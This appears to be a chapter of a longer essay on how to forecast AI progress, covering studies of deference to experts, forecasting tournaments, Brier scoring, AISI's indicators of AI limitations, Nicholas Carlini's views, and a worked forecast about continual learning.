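People who have just discovered their own ignorance might listen more to experts. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion* (Meyers, Turpin and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five studies. Participants rated a statement such as "Trade with China makes most Americans better off", saw how 100 people had supposedly answered, and rated it again. Some participants read that the 100 were economists and others that they were members of the public, but the answers were the same.

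In the first study, which had no writing exercise, participants moved about as far toward the public as toward the economists. In the next three, they wrote an explanation first and then moved further toward the economists than toward the public. In the second study, for example, they moved 0.33 points toward the economists and 0.11 toward the public on a five-point scale. Explaining how a helicopter flies worked about as well as explaining the economic issue.

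Only the fifth study had a dedicated control group, whose members copied out a passage instead of explaining anything. People who explained moved 0.32 points toward economists and 0.15 toward the public, while people who copied moved 0.28 and 0.16. The difference between the groups is too small to distinguish from chance. The effect reappeared when Meyers and colleagues pooled all 2,862 participants, but that analysis partly compares people from different studies, and the effect was not significant when they pooled only the last two studies. They also hesitate to extend the result beyond economics.

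Even if the effect is real, trying to explain a claim could make certainty borrowed from experts worse. Someone who is sure that experts have proved a limit may find that they can't explain the proof, and decide to trust the experts even more. That is an improvement if the experts exist and are reliable on the question, but if nobody has proved anything, it strengthens the mistake. This is a good reason to look for the source before trying to explain the claim.

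### An hour of training

The best evidence on forecasting comes from tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to different conditions, some of which included training. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years and 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from reference classes (sets of similar past cases), average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

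The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, grouped by how long a question had been open. The project used the original version of the score, which runs from 0 to 2. For yes-or-no questions, this score is double the version used so far, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
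| Working alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters in teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Teamwork helped more than training did. The researchers picked the top 2% of forecasters from the first year and put them together, so the superforecasters' scores reflect both their ability and the benefit of working with other strong forecasters, and don't measure the effect of any treatment. Their lead didn't shrink in the second year, so it wasn't just luck.

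Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each of four years. That would lower a score of 0.40 to between 0.36 and 0.38, a small gain for so little training. In the last year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used, and forecasts that used reference classes were more accurate. Forecasters chose when to tick the box, though, so some of the difference may come from their using reference classes on easier questions.

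The tournaments provide less evidence about keeping score. All the forecasters, including the untrained ones, could see their own scores, so there was no comparison with people who didn't keep score. Forecasters with a year's experience in the tournament did not do significantly better than newcomers. But those who updated their forecasts more often tended to be more accurate, according to *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015).

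Keeping score is the only way to find out whether events a person gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. If the person's estimates are accurate, five or more of twenty independent events will happen only about 4% of the time, so someone who sees five should suspect their estimates are too low. Forecasts about AI are rarely independent, and collecting twenty results can take years. Calibration games are quicker, though doing well in one doesn't guarantee good calibration about AI. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes a game that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy planned for its staff and later made public.

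### Combining forecasts

Averaging is the simplest way to combine forecasts. Suppose three people give an event 10%, 30% and 50%, and it happens. On the 0-to-1 version of the Brier score, where lower is better, they get 0.81, 0.49 and 0.25, which average 0.52. Their average forecast of 30% scores 0.49. The average forecast always beats the forecasters' average score by the variance of their forecasts, so using it can't do worse, on average, than picking one forecaster at random.

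Averaging forecasts doesn't correct a mistake that all the forecasters share. If they all took their doubts from the same headline, the average reflects those doubts too.

Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting tournaments*, credit the Good Judgment Project's victory over the simple crowd average partly to better algorithms for combining forecasts. One standard adjustment pushes the average away from 50%, because people who each hold a different piece of the evidence tend to be too cautious individually. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5, for instance, turns 10% into 3.6%. This improves the forecast when the crowd leans the right way but worsens it when the crowd leans the wrong way, as forecasters did in 2022 on AI's exam and olympiad results. If an event given a 10% chance happens, the adjustment raises the logarithmic penalty from 3.3 to 4.8 bits.

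### Does the skill carry over to AI?

General forecasting skill probably carries over only in part to forecasts about AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were further off than subject experts on some AI results, though the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The habits of good forecasters may carry over, but *The psychology of intelligence analysis* reports that the best ones also understood geopolitics better than the others did, and knowledge of geopolitics doesn't help with forecasts about reinforcement learning.

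The 2025 AI forecasting survey provides some evidence that knowing the subject helps forecasters. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff, who study AI's future for a living, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did well at forecasting hacking test results and public concern about AI, but each expected too much progress on at least one benchmark. Only staff who agreed to be named are included, so colleagues who did badly could be missing.

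### Indicators fixed in advance

People who wait for AI to succeed before deciding what would have impressed them can explain away any success. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a list of signs of progress to watch for. *Understanding AI Trajectories* (Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews, published research and a workshop to identify eight indicators of progress against the limitations AI systems had as of September 2025. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025) summarizes the work under six headings. The last column of the table below compares them with the evidence from late 2026.

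| Limitation | Evidence of progress that AISI suggested | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to check | Wins in competitions that people must judge, such as essay prizes | Improving, but behind checkable tasks |
| Tasks that take people a long time | METR's time horizons | Up to 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months |
| Messy environments | Field tests, such as running a vending machine business | Agents still do worse on messier tasks |
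| Reliability | Tests of hallucination and of long chains of reasoning | Hallucination persists, and success rates are uneven |
| Adaptability | Tests of memory, and models that update their own weights outside the lab | Models learn small games from notes, but ordinary use doesn't change their weights |
| Original insight | AI hypotheses that hold up, and AI-written papers in top journals | AI solved one famous mathematical problem and helped to solve another |

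AI's capacity for original insight has changed the most. In October 2025, most experts AISI interviewed called the lack of it a major shortcoming, and eleven months later OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. AISI also expected models to complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate by 2030, because METR's time horizons were then doubling every seven months. If the current rate holds and the measure still works for tasks that long, a horizon of 27 hours would reach a working month, about 170 hours, around September 2027.

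AISI mostly interviewed people who think scaling LLMs could be enough for AGI, and it warns that their views don't cover the full range of expert opinion. A sceptic might have chosen different indicators. The summary also gives few thresholds or dates, so two people could disagree about whether the same essay prize counts. An indicator becomes a forecast only when someone adds a number, a deadline and a probability. Developers may also train models for tests they know people are watching, which makes the scores less informative about everything else.

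### Bets and yearly surveys

A public bet forces both sides to agree on a test. Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, have bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The odds a person accepts also indicate how likely they think they are to win. Someone who stakes $100 to win $900 should think the chance of winning is at least 10%, whereas an even bet shows only which side of 50% each person is on.

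People can still disagree about who won a bet. Scott Alexander judged his own bet about image generators and had to withdraw his first claim of victory. A neutral judge chosen at the start would have prevented this. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project stayed anonymous on the 2025 survey's leaderboard because he was in charge of deciding the results.

Yearly surveys collect more forecasts than bets do. AI Futures Project and AI Digest ran another for 2026, with questions about benchmark scores, revenue, AI's effect on productivity and public opinion. The results arrive soon enough for people to learn from them, unlike those of a forecast for 2040. But AI Futures Project notes that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that the same group is right to expect machines to beat people at every cognitive task by 2030. That inference is weak, because people can predict next year's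 scores correctly without knowing what those scores will lead to.

### Carlini's wide error margins

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, used to think language models were toys. He was fairly certain that predicting the next token could not produce an internal model of the world, or coherent text longer than a few paragraphs. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025), he reviews his talks from about 2018 to 2021 and calls himself "clearly and obviously wrong".

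Carlini now argues that people should take two very different futures seriously. Within three to five years, language models might do most economically useful mental work better than human experts, or they might only be cheaper and somewhat better than in 2025. He expects something in between. Physics explains why a hot air balloon can't reach the moon, but he knows of no such law for language models. He still believes that something fundamental will get in the way of exponential growth, but admits that he has "no earthly idea what that limitation will be".

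His case for a plateau relies on a comparison with the American space program. NASA's share of the federal budget grew about fortyfold in the seven years after its founding in 1958, and twelve people walked on the moon between 1969 and 1972. But funding fell, and nobody returned to the surface in the next fifty years. Progress in AI has also depended on rapidly growing spending, and investors could lose patience before the technology reaches its limits.

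Carlini asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to commit in advance to a capability that would change their mind if a model showed it. His suggestions include learning a new board game from its rules and generating new knowledge. The mathematical proofs of 2026 were new knowledge by any ordinary standard, and GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games without even being given the rules.

Wide margins make a forecast less informative, however. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question avoids large penalties but gives no information about which answer is more likely, and the superforecasters easily score better. "Both futures are possible" can't be scored until someone assigns probabilities. A forecaster who agreed with Carlini in 2025 might have given 20% to each extreme and 60% to the middle, which limits the worst penalty to 2.3 bits.

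### From "LLMs cannot learn continually" to a forecast

AISI reports that some experts thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning, meaning that a model keeps improving from experience after its release. It also reports that current systems arguably have no natural way to do this by themselves. This is an opinion about current systems and doesn't prove that future systems will have the same limit.

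One argument is that a model can't get better at a job by doing it, because training sets its weights and using it doesn't change them. This conclusion doesn't follow if the system can keep notes, or if its developers let it update its weights. A forecaster therefore has to decide what counts as the system. An employer would include the notes, while a scientist interested in the network itself would exclude them.

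| Part of the question | Choice |
|---|---|
| Deadline | An independent group publishes results by December 31, 2027; if nobody runs the test, the question is void |
| System boundary | The best public product built on an LLM, including its notes, search tools and any automatic changes to its weights, with no person editing them during the test |
| Test | Four companies each give it ten bookkeeping tasks a day for 20 working days and correct its mistakes as they would a new employee's |
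| Comparison | A fresh copy, which has the company's handbook but no experience there, also does the last 50 tasks |
| Success | In at least three companies, the experienced copy makes no more than half as many mistakes as the fresh one |

The tasks must be hard enough for the fresh copy to make at least ten mistakes, or there would be too little left to learn. Existing memory tests wouldn't be suitable, because remembering a long conversation is different from getting better at a job.

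The earlier table of claims about language models can serve as a reference class. Of the seven claims with a usable test, three (43%) failed within about a year. Failed claims are more likely to become famous, so 25% is a more sensible starting point. In the ARC games, notes and saved reasoning were enough for learning within a session, which is a reason to go higher, but not much higher, since a month in a company is much longer than a game. A forecast of 35% seems reasonable.

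If a forecaster sees a 50% chance of a binding limit, a 60% chance of success without one and a 10% chance of success with one, the formula for combining these beliefs gives the same 35% chance of success. To justify a higher chance of a limit, the forecaster would need the kind of reason Chan asks for, an explanation of why the limit would survive researchers' efforts to remove it. Another careful forecaster could still put the chance of success at 20% or 50%.

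Two observations should change the forecast, and the forecaster should write them down now.

- **Up:** by mid-2027 a company sells a product that updates its own weights from a customer's work, and outsiders measure improvement over several weeks. If this is three times as likely in a world where the system will pass, the forecast rises from 35% to 62%.
- **Down:** by mid-2027, tests of two successive generations of models show that they improve for a few days and then get worse as their notes pile up. If this is three times as likely in a world where the system will fail, the forecast falls to 15%.

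If neither happens and the forecast stays at 35%, the penalty will be 1.5 bits if the system passes and 0.6 bits if it fails. Someone who forecasts 1% because they believe the system cannot pass will receive a penalty of 6.6 bits if it does.

### Distrusting every limit claim

Confidence that AI will soon do whatever people say it can't is often secondhand too. A person may reach this view after reading about Go, planning and the Millennium problems, or hearing that the sceptics are always wrong, without knowing which sceptics, which claims or who kept count. Carlini cites researchers' poor record of predicting what language models could never do as a reason for wide margins of error, not for confidence in the opposite.

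Overcorrecting for too much confidence in claims about AI's limits can make forecasts less accurate than the original mistake did. Suppose that 30% of these claims fail within five years. Giving every claim a 10% chance of failing would earn an average Brier score of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. Giving every claim a 90% chance would average 0.57, and giving every claim a 30% chance would average 0.21.

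To do better, a forecaster has to look at the individual claims. The claim that language models will remain vulnerable to malicious instructions is supported by a mechanism, the mixing of commands and data, and by tests of published defenses. A forecaster should give it a much lower chance of failing by 2028 than a claim supported only by the word "autoregressive".
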